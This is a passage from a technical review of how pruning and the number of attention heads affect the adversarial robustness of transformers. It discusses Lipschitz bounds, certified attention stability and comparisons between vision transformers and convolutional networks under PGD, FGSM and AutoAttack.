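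The example is much simpler than a transformer, where heads do not add directly to the margin. Layer normalisation rescales the sum of their outputs, so removing B would also change how much A contributes and how sensitive that contribution is. The outputs of later layers would change too, sometimes in ways that compensate for the removal. The values of $m_A$ and $L_A$ therefore depend on whether B is present.

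The guarantee can also be far below the true safe radius, because adding the constants ignores that two heads may react to an attack in opposite directions. Suppose the attacker can only move the input along one line, by an amount $t$, and that A contributes $2+t$ to the margin and B contributes $1-2t$. The total margin is $3-t$, so the true safe radius is 3.0, but the guarantee is only $3.0/(1+2) = 1.0$. Without B, the margin is $2+t$, and both the guarantee and the true radius are 2.0. Removing B therefore doubles the guarantee but makes the model easier to attack, because B no longer offsets the attack's effect on A.

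### Attention on unbounded inputs

The argument needs a finite Lipschitz constant $L$. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product self-attention doesn't have one if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

No single factor limits how much an attention head can amplify a small change across all inputs, as a small example shows. Suppose a head has three positions holding the numbers 0, $c$ and $-c$, and its query, key and value matrices all equal 1. At the first position all the attention scores are zero, so the head weights the three values equally and outputs 0. If an attacker changes the first number slightly, the weight shifts towards either $c$ or $-c$, and the output initially changes by $(1+2c^2)/3$ per unit of input. This rate is 67 for $c=10$ and 6,667 for $c=100$. It grows with the square of $c$ because larger numbers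 both shift the weights faster and lie further apart.

The guaranteed radius is zero when the constant is infinite, both before and after pruning. Real transformers avoid this problem because their inputs are bounded. Pixel values have limits, a vocabulary is finite, and layer normalisation keeps vectors at a standard size. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit of $\sqrt{d-1}$ on the size of any entry in a normalised vector of $d$ numbers, before the layer's learned rescaling. This limit is about 28 in GPT-2, where $d$ is 768.

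A finite Lipschitz constant can still be too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues compared a Lipschitz-based bound on the error of a linear approximation to a small four-layer transformer with an estimate from sampled perturbations. Even after they increased the estimate by half for safety, it was at most 1.33% of the Lipschitz bound. A change in such a loose bound after pruning is weak evidence of whether the model has become easier or harder to attack.

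### A bound that pruning cannot raise

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge et al., 2025) proves a result about pruning individual weights in reinforcement learning, where a model called a policy chooses actions and collects rewards. An attacker changes what the policy observes at every step by at most $\varepsilon$, while the environment continues from its true state. The robustness gap in a state $s$ is the expected total reward without an attacker, $V(s)$, minus the expected total reward under the worst attacker, $\tilde V(s)$.

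The policy must be a feedforward network, which applies weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_n$ one after another with simple functions called activations in between and has no attention. It outputs either probabilities for a fixed list of actions or a normal distribution with fixed variance. Pedley and colleagues bound the network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying one number per layer, together with the constants $L_{\sigma_\ell}$ of the activations:

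$$\tilde L = \prod_{\ell=1}^{n-1} L_{\sigma_\ell}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{n}\min\Bigl\{\|W_\ell\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1\|W_\ell\|_\infty}\Bigr\}$$

Here $\|W\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and $\|W\|_1$ and $\|W\|_\infty$ are the largest column sum and row sum of absolute values. Their theorem limits the robustness gap in every state:

$$\max_s\,\bigl[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\bigr] \;\le\; \alpha\,c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon$$

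The factor $\alpha$ depends on the size of the rewards and on how heavily the policy discounts future ones, and $c$ depends on the type of policy. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of the three norms, so it can't increase $\tilde L$ or the bound.

This result is weaker than the title suggests, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the gap. The true gap can grow while the bound falls, just as the true safe radius shrank in the example with $2+t$ and $1-2t$. Deleting every weight brings $\tilde L$ to zero and closes the gap, but only because the policy's actions no longer depend on its observations, which also makes the policy useless.

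Pedley and colleagues account for this in a second result. They measure regret, which is how far a policy's reward falls short of that of a chosen comparison policy. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta'$ for the pruned ones and $\Delta\theta$ for what pruning removed, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{attack}}(\theta') \;\le\; \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{clean}}(\theta) + \alpha\,c\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{par}}\,\|\Delta\theta\| + \alpha\,c\,\tilde L_{\theta'}\,\varepsilon$$

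where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{par}}$ measures how strongly the policy's output reacts to changes in its weights. Pruning lowers the last term but adds the middle one, so the sum may go either way.

The first bound is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward for one step. Two total rewards can never differ by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if $c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon$ is below roughly 0.01. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge the looseness and offer a sharper estimate based on the states the policy visits, but they have no guarantee that pruning won't raise it.

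The experiments used simulated walking and running robots, and pruned the networks during training. The theorem doesn't cover a whole training run, because training can enlarge the remaining weights between pruning steps. In the Hopper task, performance under attack improved until about 40% of the weights had been removed. In Walker2d, it improved at first but collapsed when more than 50% were removed. At the best pruning level for each task and method, performance under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the unpruned network. The gains were smaller and less consistent against an attack guided by the policy's own estimate of future reward.

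### Weight concentrated in a few parts

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They call a layer compressible if a few of its parts hold nearly all of its weight, so that an engineer could drop the rest. To make this exact, list the sizes of the parts as a vector $\nu$, and let $\nu_k$ be the same vector with everything except its $k$ largest entries set to zero. The layer is compressible to the degree $\eta$ if

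$$\frac{\|\nu-\nu_k\|}{\|\nu\|} \le \eta$$

The parts can be neurons, which are the rows of the weight matrix, or singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. For singular values, Barsbey and colleagues prove that the largest stretch, $\|W\|_2$, satisfies

$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-\eta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

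where $h$ is the width of the layer and $\beta$ measures how unequal the top $k$ values are. At a given Frobenius norm, the bound rises as the weight concentrates in fewer directions.

A 4-by-4 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1, 1, 1, 1 and one with 2, 0, 0, 0 both have a Frobenius norm of 2. The second is far more compressible, but it doubles a perturbation along its first direction, while the first magnifies nothing. Barsbey and colleagues also prove a lower limit on this magnification. If exactly $k$ singular values of a matrix $W$ are nonzero, the largest is at least $\|W\|_F/\sqrt{k}$, so concentrating the norm in fewer singular values raises the magnification itself as well as the upper bound on it.

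Multiplying the layer bounds and correcting for how well the dominant directions of neighbouring layers align gives a bound $\hat L$ on the Lipschitz constant of a fully connected ReLU network. For a two-class problem, Barsbey and colleagues conclude that an attack of size $\delta$ can raise the average loss by at most $\delta\,\hat L\,\|C\|$, where $C$ holds the weights of the final classifier. In a small network for handwritten digits, this bound was about ten times the measured increase in loss, but the two had a correlation of 0.947.

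The proof doesn't extend to transformers, so Barsbey and colleagues tested them experimentally. They fine-tuned two pretrained image transformers with a penalty that pushes weight into fewer neurons, then attacked them with AutoPGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, at a quarter of the usual limit on pixel changes. Without the penalty, a Swin Transformer classified 88.9% of street-number images correctly and 38.4% under attack. With the strongest penalty, it scored 87.5% and 8.3%. A vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.0% to 82.9% on clean images and from 38.3% to 11.1% under attack. The Swin result is more informative because robust accuracy fell by 30 points while clean accuracy fell by only 1.4. The penalty made these models easier to prune, but Barsbey and colleagues attacked them unpruned.

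### Whether the two results conflict

The two theorems are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Pedley and colleagues compare a network before and after deleting some of its weights and leaving the others unchanged, which reduces the total weight. Barsbey and colleagues compare networks with the same total weight distributed differently.

The diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 1, 1 shows how the two fit together. Deleting two entries leaves 1, 1, 0, 0. The largest stretch is still 1, consistent with Pedley and colleagues' theorem, and the Frobenius norm drops from 2 to 1.41. If retraining then restores the norm to 2 by enlarging the two remaining entries equally, each becomes 1.41 and so does the largest stretch, so in this example the retraining raises the sensitivity and the deletion does not.

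Barsbey and colleagues found a result consistent with this in ResNet18, a convolutional image network. After they pruned whole filters and fine-tuned the rest, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy. The same could happen with attention heads, because the experiments that removed the largest shares of them also relied on retraining.

It also matters whether the deleted weights are scattered or form whole units. Barsbey and colleagues' bound for neurons contains both effects:

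$$\|W\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{1-\eta_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h\,k_r}+h\,\eta_r}{k_\nu}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

Here $k_r$ is the number of important weights within each neuron and $k_\nu$ is the number of important neurons. Deleting scattered weights reduces $k_r$, which lowers the bound, while concentrating the layer in fewer neurons reduces $k_\nu$, which raises it. In the experiments, a penalty on individual weights offset the harm from concentrated neurons but didn't help when singular values were concentrated.

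Neither theorem covers attention heads, and Pedley and colleagues leave transformers and the removal of whole units to future work. Part of their argument still applies, because removing a head is equivalent to setting its block of the output projection $W^O$ to zero. This deletes many single weights at once, so none of the norms of $W^O$ can rise. The argument does not extend to the rest of the transformer, because softmax attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant and layer normalisation becomes more sensitive as the vector it rescales shrinks. Removing a head tends to shrink that vector, so a realistic bound for a transformer could rise after pruning.

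Barsbey and colleagues' theory also raises the possibility that relying on only a few heads gives an attacker a few especially effective directions. The Swin result doesn't test this, because their penalty acted on neurons rather than heads.

### Certifying what a head attends to

Because global constants are loose for transformers, a verifier can instead examine one input at a time, together with every small change to it. Zhang and colleagues apply this approach to the attention weights of individual heads. Their attacker may change each number in the token vectors by up to $\varepsilon$.

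Some verification methods write each token's vector as a centre plus terms in shared variables, which range from −1 to 1 and together cover every permitted perturbation. This description stays exact through linear layers, and the dot product of a query and a key becomes a quadratic polynomial in the same variables. Sharing the variables gives much tighter bounds. For example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x \cdot x$ lies between 0 and 1, but a method that treats the two factors as independent can only conclude that the product lies between −1 and 1.

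Softmax is not a polynomial, so the method encloses its possible outputs in a slightly larger set, then shrinks that set by requiring the attention weights to add up to one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, token 1's weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, token 2's between 0.3 and 0.5, and token 3's between 0.2 and 0.4. The three lower limits add up to one, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and token 1 always gets the most attention. Without the requirement, the ranges would allow tokens 1 and 2 to tie at 0.5.

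The method can certify three properties over the whole set of perturbations: that the same token keeps receiving the most attention, that chosen tokens keep at least a given share of it, and that attention entropy stays within a given range.

### The pruning case

Zhang and colleagues used these certificates to choose which head to prune in the 1,218-parameter transformer described earlier, where removing either of two heads left clean accuracy at 100%. The model must find one token, which they call a duplicate, although their training details describe it as a specially marked token at a random position.

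The usual measurements gave no good reason to prefer either head. Their attention entropies on clean inputs were similar, at 1.69 for Head 0 and 1.58 for Head 1, although the gradient rule favoured Head 1, whose gradient norm was 0.131 against 0.0000027 for Head 0. The heads also differed in certified robustness. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the most-attended token provably stayed the same in 97% of cases for Head 1 and 72% for Head 0. The certified rates for keeping a set share of attention on chosen tokens were 58% for Head 1 and 25% for Head 0. PGD attacks at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ confirmed the difference, changing the most-attended token in 5.0% of positions for Head 1 and 18.3% for Head 0.

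Zhang and colleagues removed Head 1, even though its attention is more stable. Under attack, the model that kept Head 0 stayed at 100%, while the one that kept Head 1 fell to 90% at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $0.05$.

They attribute Head 1's stability to its attention depending little on the input. The important token can be anywhere in the sequence, so a useful head has to move its attention as the content changes. Attention can be stable because the evidence for one token is strong, or because the head attends in much the same way to any input. A certificate of stability doesn't distinguish the two. Some heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, look robust because they largely ignore their input.

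The explanation is plausible, but other measurements complicate it. On clean inputs, Head 1 gave the important token 38% of its attention and Head 0 gave it 26%, even though Head 1 is supposedly the head that isn't tracking it. The correct answer also stays the same within the small set of perturbations, so an ideal head would find the token wherever it was and keep attending to it despite the noise. Zhang and colleagues treat movement in a head's attention under noise as a sign that the head responds to content. That seems to have worked here, but in another model the same movement could mean that the head is easy to disrupt.

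The choice of Head 0 also does not contradict the margin argument, which favours removing sensitive heads. That argument concerns how much an attack moves the final answer, and attention can move a lot without changing the answer. The experiment measures sensitivity directly, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and by that measure Head 0 was the less sensitive head. A pruning rule that uses a large input gradient as a sign of importance may therefore keep the head through which the attack works. Reversing the rule would not solve this in general, because the certificates and the gradient rule chose the same head in 12 of the 20 training runs.

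The input gradient also differs from the gradient importance score of Michel and colleagues, which measures how the loss responds to a head's switch. So the experiment doesn't show that the standard score would have picked the wrong head.

The certificates' six-point average advantage over the 20 runs at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ came from the eight runs where the two rules chose different heads. The certificates did better in all eight, by 10 points in six and 30 points in two. A one-sided Wilcoxon test, which compares the two results run by run, gave $p = 0.0042$. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the mean was 87.0% with the certificates and 81.5% with the other rule ($p = 0.0118$). The advantage is unlikely to be chance, but the mean score was well below 100% even with the certificates.

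The certificates cover only the attention patterns. Zhang and colleagues used PGD attacks to measure accuracy, so a stronger attack might lower it further for either model. With just two candidates, an engineer could skip the certificates, attack both pruned models and keep the one that stayed more accurate. Certificates could be more valuable in a model with hundreds of heads, where testing every combination is impossible.

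### Two GPT-2 heads with the same role

Zhang and colleagues also certified heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, but did not prune any of them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) had identified heads 1 and 10 in the first layer as "duplicate token heads", which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Two heads with the same role are candidates for pruning because one might be able to replace the other.

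On 60 sentences with a repeated name, head 10 attended as expected in all 60 and head 1 in 36. With perturbations of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify that the most-attended token stayed the same in 100% of sentences for head 10 and 1.7% for head 1. At 0.001 the rates were 95% and zero, and at 0.002 both were zero. The results without perturbation already suggested that head 1 was less reliable, although Zhang and colleagues describe the gap in certification rates as invisible to inspection of single inputs.

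The two heads are therefore not interchangeable. Removing head 10 because head 1 does the same job would leave a head whose attention has almost no certified stability. However, the small transformer shows why stability alone can't determine which head to keep. Deciding that would require removing each head separately and attacking the resulting model.

The method certifies a smaller share of cases in deeper layers. At a perturbation size of 0.001, Zhang and colleagues certified that the most-attended token was stable in 70.2% of cases in GPT-2's first layer, 47.9% in the second and 27.1% in the third. Their attacks failed to change that token in 72.7%, 78.1% and 62.5% of cases, so many heads in the deeper layers may be stable even though the method cannot prove it. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases at half that perturbation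 size, and each input took about 45 minutes.

The results are also not strictly proven beyond the first layer. The method approximates the earlier layers by a linear function and has to bound the error. The closed-form bound is very loose, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the error from 30 sampled perturbations and add a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks of final outputs, which is good evidence but not a guarantee.

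In GPT-2's first layer, Zhang and colleagues certified the share of attention on chosen tokens as robust in 95.4% of cases at a perturbation size of 0.001, but their own attacks left it intact in only 89.0%. At 0.005, the figures were 85.4% and 44.8%. They write that the attacks disrupted cases that the method had certified. A valid certificate rules out any successful attack, so either some of these certificates are wrong or the two tests measured different things. The comparison of heads 1 and 10 used the other property, the most-attended token, and its certified rates in the first layer stayed below the rates left intact by the attacks.

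Finally, the perturbations are tiny. In BERT-tiny, a small language model that Zhang and colleagues also tested, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance between the two closest tokens in the vocabulary. Word-swapping attacks such as TextFooler make far larger changes, so these certificates don't apply to them.

Heads that look equally safe under a threat model with small changes can also differ under one with larger changes. Both first-layer heads of BERT-tiny passed every test with changes of size 0.002. When Zhang and colleagues instead certified the heads over all blends of five paraphrases of a sentence, a much larger set, one head kept its most-attended token in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the sentence, and the other in 0% to 57%.

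## Comparisons of models built with different heads or without attention

Training a small image transformer with more attention heads, up to about eight per layer, makes it somewhat harder to fool, but the gain is only a few percentage points under weak attacks. Changing the training method makes a much larger difference, even when the heads are identical. One network with no attention is also more robust than several transformers. All these models differed from the start of training, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence about removing heads from a trained model.

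### Head count at a fixed width

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, trained the image transformer DeiT-Ti with six different numbers of heads. The model has 12 layers and learned to classify photographs from the standard ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. Every version divided vectors of length 192 equally among its heads, so the head in the one-head version had a width of 192 and each head in the 12-head version had a width of 16. Mao and colleagues then attacked the models with FGSM and five-step PGD. Both attacks had a limit of 1, which must mean 1/255 of the pixel range.

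| Heads per layer | Width of each head | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Share surviving FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 69.0% | 17.6% | 4.3% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 96 | 71.7% | 21.4% | 6.1% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 48 | 73.1% | 22.8% | 7.1% | 31.2% |
| 6 | 32 | 73.4% | 24.6% | 7.7% | 33.5% |
| 8 | 24 | 73.9% | 25.2% | 8.2% | 34.1% |
| 12 | 16 | 73.5% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 33.6% |

The last column is accuracy under FGSM divided by clean accuracy. The number of parameters can't explain the trend, because the query, key, value and output matrices are each 192 by 192 regardless of the number of heads. Adding heads lets a layer form more separate attention patterns, but it also makes each head narrower, with fewer numbers for comparing a query with a key, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The slight decline at 12 heads may mean that extra heads have stopped helping, or that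 a width of 16 is too small. It may also be chance, since the models with six, eight and 12 heads differ by less than one point on every measure and Mao and colleagues list one result for each.

Clean accuracy is another confound, because it rose by 4.9 points between one head and eight. If the share surviving FGSM had stayed at 25.5%, that rise would have added only 1.2 points to accuracy under attack, which actually rose by 7.6. But there is no reason to expect the share to stay constant, because a model that fits its task better tends to have larger margins, which make it harder to attack even if it is just as sensitive to changes in its input. The eight-head model was also better on sketches, artistic renderings and images with added noise or blur, so its advantage was not specific to attacks.

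However, robustness doesn't always rise with clean accuracy. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues changed the resolution at which some of DeiT-Ti's layers work. One version reached 76.4% clean accuracy, 4.2 points above the standard model, but its accuracy fell from 22.3% to 17.5% under FGSM and from 6.2% to 1.9% under PGD. The number of heads therefore seems to have some effect of its own on robustness.

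The size of that effect is uncertain because the attacks were weak. The six models ranked in the same order under FGSM and PGD, which is reassuring, but two other changes that Mao and colleagues made to DeiT-Ti had opposite effects under the two attacks. A different way of turning image patches into vectors raised accuracy under FGSM from 22.3% to 25.4% but lowered it under PGD from 6.2% to 4.7%. Restricting attention to small windows of the image lowered accuracy under FGSM to 21.0% and raised it under PGD to 9.0%.

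Even a longer PGD attack can give the wrong order. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked three published DeiT models in which every head has a width of 64, so that adding heads makes the whole model wider:

| Model | Heads per layer | Clean accuracy | Under 40-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 3 | 72.3% | 36.8% | 23.4% |
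| DeiT-S | 6 | 77.7% | 48.9% | 30.2% |
| DeiT-B | 12 | 81.3% | 46.6% | 20.4% |

The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeiT-B beat DeiT-Ti by almost ten points under PGD but was three points worse under AutoAttack. Because these models differ in size as well as in head count, the comparison doesn't contradict the results at fixed width, but it does show that AutoAttack could change the order in which PGD ranks models.

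### Heads as noise filters

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, offer a theory of why more heads might help. It starts from the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation $Z$ discards most of a noisy input $X$ but keeps what is relevant to the clean version $X'$:

$$\min_{f(Z|X)}\; I(X,Z) - I(Z,X')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. One way to approach this goal is to sort the image patches into clusters and replace each cluster with an average of its members. Zhou and colleagues assume that the patch vectors form Gaussian clusters of the same shape with little noise, and show that one step of this procedure then resembles an attention head. The keys act as cluster centres, the softmax assigns patches to clusters, and the weighted average produces new centres. Zhou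 and colleagues describe multi-head attention as a mixture of information bottlenecks because different heads tend to focus on different parts of an object.

The resemblance isn't exact, because each patch's weights in the derived step add up to one across the clusters, whereas the weights in an attention head add up to one across the patches it averages.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of heads while keeping the total width fixed. More heads made the model more robust, but the narrower heads lowered clean accuracy, and the best trade-off was a width of 32 per head. Mao and colleagues found similar best widths, with heads of width 24 and 32 doing about equally well. But Zhou and colleagues measured robustness on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression errors to ImageNet images without choosing them to fool a particular model.

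Averaging removes random noise much better than it removes an attack. If a head averages $n$ patches equally and each carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the average shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, a 14-fold reduction for the 196 patches of a standard ImageNet input. If an attacker instead shifts every patch by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, the average also shifts by $\varepsilon$. The theory gives a reason to expect resistance to random noise, but attackers can coordinate their changes so that they don't cancel.

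Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, tested the theory on the Swin Transformer, which computes attention within windows of the image and has four stages with different numbers of heads. An image generator changes the style of each image step by step to raise the tested model's loss, stopping when a panel of large pretrained models no longer recognises the original object. The score is accuracy on the changed images divided by accuracy on the originals.

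| Heads in the four stages | Clean accuracy | Score | Accuracy on changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 80.82% | 64.85% | 52.4% |
| 3, 6, 12, 24 | 81.98% | 67.48% | 55.3% |
| 4, 8, 16, 32 | 81.67% | 69.73% | 56.9% |
| 5, 10, 20, 40 | 81.05% | 69.97% | 56.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. This score rises with every increase in heads, but accuracy on the changed images does not rise at the last step, so the final gain comes entirely from lower clean accuracy.

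Measurement error could account for much of the rest. Elsewhere in their results, Zhang, Liu and colleagues report the same clean accuracy for the model with 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads but a score of 67.26%. This differs from its score in the table by 2.5 points, which is half the table's range. The models may also differ in more than the number of heads. The standard Swin model of this size has a first-stage width of 128, which can't be divided equally among three or five heads, so two of the four models must differ from it in some other way.

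Results from this test don't carry over to attacks with a pixel limit either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave Swin a score of 67.26%, DeiT 52.41% and an ordinary vision transformer 48.02%, and suggested that Swin came first because it has the most heads. When Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on models from the same families with the same numbers of heads, the order was reversed, with the ordinary vision transformer keeping 39.8% accuracy, DeiT 20.4% and Swin 2.4%. The two teams may have used different trained weights, but a gap this large makes it hard to treat the number of heads as a general source of robustness.

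### Training with few heads and pruning to few heads

A model trained with one head per layer is not what an engineer gets by pruning a larger model down to one head. In the experiment of Mao and colleagues, reducing the number of heads made the remaining ones wider. Pruning leaves their width unchanged, so the layer gets smaller. An attention layer with vectors of length $d$ and $H$ heads of width $d_h$ has

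$$4\,d\,H\,d_h$$

weights in its four matrices, ignoring bias terms. DeiT-Ti normally has three heads of width 64, which gives 147,456 weights per layer. Mao and colleagues' one-head model has the same number. Pruning two of the three heads leaves 49,152 weights and a single head of width 64, and no row of their table describes such a model.

Models trained with fewer heads also differ from pruned models in what their heads have learned. If a model has only one head from the start, training has to fit every useful attention pattern into that head or do without some of them. A pruned model keeps a head that developed alongside others, and the feed-forward layers around it learned to use all of them. The pruned model can perform better on clean inputs. For example, Voita and colleagues pruned a translation model to 26 heads, and it outperformed a model trained from scratch with the same heads.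 Experiments that train models with different numbers of heads may therefore overstate how much pruning hurts performance, but nobody can tell from clean scores whether the same holds under attack.

Pruning can also target particular heads. Suppose four of a model's 12 heads output zero on every input. Deleting them leaves eight heads that compute the same function, so the model is just as robust. A model trained with eight heads would have different weights throughout and could be more or less robust. But if one of the 12 heads does something that no other head can replace, deleting it could do far more damage than the small difference between models trained with 11 and 12 heads would suggest.

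Mao and colleagues attribute their result to heads that together represent the image completely and without redundancy. If that is right, removing a redundant head should do little harm. But they did not measure head redundancy in any of their models or remove any heads after training, so their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### Transformers against networks without attention heads

Comparing transformers with other kinds of network gives a rough idea of how much attention as a whole contributes to robustness. In text classification, the main alternative used to be the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. According to Shao and colleagues, studies that swapped words or characters usually found transformers more robust than recurrent and convolutional networks. *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* (Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues,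 2019) gave a theoretical explanation. Some of these studies used transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, so their results reflect pretraining as well as attention.

For images, the main alternative is the convolutional network, which slides small filters over the picture. Shao and colleagues attacked published transformers and convolutional networks with AutoAttack, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures for each model. At a perturbation limit of 0.001, ViT-S/16, a plain vision transformer, kept 48.1% accuracy. The older convolutional networks ResNet18 and VGG16 kept 14.3% and 16.7%, and ConvNeXt-S, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows many design features from transformers, kept 15.9%.

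These attacks were very small. A limit of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 255-step pixel scale, so an ordinary image file could not store the change. At 0.003, still less than one step, ViT-S/16's accuracy fell to 6.0%, and at 0.01 it classified nothing correctly. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. Transformers with ordinary training are thus harder to fool than convolutional networks only within a narrow range of very small perturbations, beyond which both fail completely.

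Shao and colleagues also compared certified robustness, using a method called randomized smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a denoising network, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the next has probability $p_B$, no change smaller than $R$ can alter the result:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

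Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $R$ limits the Euclidean length of the whole change across all pixels, rather than the change to each pixel. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is 0.32. In practice the probabilities are estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

At a radius of 0.5, Shao and colleagues certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet50. Most of the difference between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50 has little to do with attacks, because ViT-S/16 with the denoiser was already more accurate on noisy images without any attack (64.8% versus 47.8%). Shao and colleagues also found it harder to train a denoiser for ResNet50, so part of the gap may come from the denoiser rather than the classifier.

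### The frequency explanation

Shao and colleagues attribute the advantage of vision transformers to the kind of detail they use. An image contains low frequencies, such as smooth changes in brightness, and high frequencies, such as fine texture and sharp edges. Convolutional networks can pick up fine patterns that correlate with the label but that people hardly see, and an attacker can easily disturb these patterns.

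To test this, Shao and colleagues created a perturbation with PGD, split it into frequencies and added only some of them to the image. When they raised the perturbation limit from 0.001 to 0.01 and added only low frequencies, accuracy fell by about 16 points for both the convolutional ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, a larger plain vision transformer. With only high frequencies, it fell from 66.3% to 33.4% for the transformer and from 47.7% to 3.3% for the ResNet.

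The high-frequency result is convincing because both models faced the same kind of test and one failed much more often. The low-frequency result is weaker evidence because Shao and colleagues' formula applies the filter after PGD has finished, so PGD never searches for the most harmful low-frequency change. The low-frequency filter also keeps only about 2% of the perturbation's components, compared with about 73% for the high-frequency filter. A model that withstands the filtered perturbation may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for low frequencies.

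A variant of ViT-B/16 shows that this resistance doesn't come from the heads alone. In this variant, a convolutional ResNet processes the image and passes its features to a transformer with the same number of layers and the same width as the original. The variant's clean accuracy was higher than the original's (84.0% versus 75.7%), but its accuracy was lower under high-frequency perturbations with a limit of 0.01 (7.3% versus 33.4%) and under AutoAttack with a limit of 0.001 (27.7% versus 39.8%). Its attention layers received features in which fine detail mattered more.

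Similarly, MLP-Mixer fell to 6.7% under the same high-frequency perturbations. Like ViT-B/16, it works directly on image patches, but it combines them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. Dividing an image into patches is therefore not enough for this kind of resistance, and attention may contribute to it when the input comes straight from the patches.

### The training-recipe objection

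Vision transformers are usually trained for longer, and on more heavily altered images, than older convolutional networks were. The standard DeiT recipe uses 300 passes through the data and alters images by blending pairs, pasting parts of one into another and erasing random areas. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that convolutional networks can match the adversarial robustness of transformers if they are trained with such recipes.

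The results of Mao and colleagues fit this argument. They tested two versions of ResNet-50 with the same number of parameters and the same computing cost, and compared them with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 76.1% | 12.2% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50, improved | 79.0% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 40.7% | 16.7% |

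The two ResNets share an architecture, so their training presumably accounts for the difference. The improved ResNet closes about 85% of the gap to DeiT-S under FGSM and 73% under PGD. One convolutional network, EfficientNet-B4, did better than DeiT-S, with 44.6% under FGSM and 18.5% under PGD, although it uses larger images. Several transformers did worse than the improved ResNet, including a Swin model (7.3% under PGD) and PVT-Small (3.1%), which reduces image resolution in stages.

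Shao and colleagues tested models whose designers had tuned each one separately, arguing that a shared training recipe may suit one design better than another. This allows a fair comparison of what each kind of network can achieve, but it makes attention's contribution hard to isolate, because the models differ in training data and method as well as in architecture. For instance, their ViT-S/16 was pretrained on 14 million images, while their ResNet18 was trained only on ImageNet.

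The gap has been harder to close on images that differ from the training data but are not adversarial. Bai and colleagues trained a small DeiT with four heads per layer and a ResNet-18 of similar size under the same recipe, and the transformer still performed much better on unusual, corrupted and restyled images. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) also applied the DeiT recipe to an updated ResNet. It matched DeiT-S on clean images but remained significantly less robust to such changes, and they concluded that the architecture is the key to this robustness.

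Architecture includes much more than attention heads, though. Zhou and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 that classified 38.8% of ImageNet-C images correctly and changed it step by step. Training it with the DeiT recipe raised accuracy to 43.9%. Adding squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel of the image features but have no heads, raised it to 50.1%, and a different way of reducing resolution raised it to 52.1%. Their vision transformer, trained with the same recipe, scored 58.0%, so these changes closed about two thirds of the original gap without adding any attention heads.

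The remaining third may not come from heads either. ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, scored 59.1% in tests by Zhou and colleagues, slightly above DeiT-S at 58.1%. It is also larger, with 29 million parameters against 22 million.

### After adversarial training

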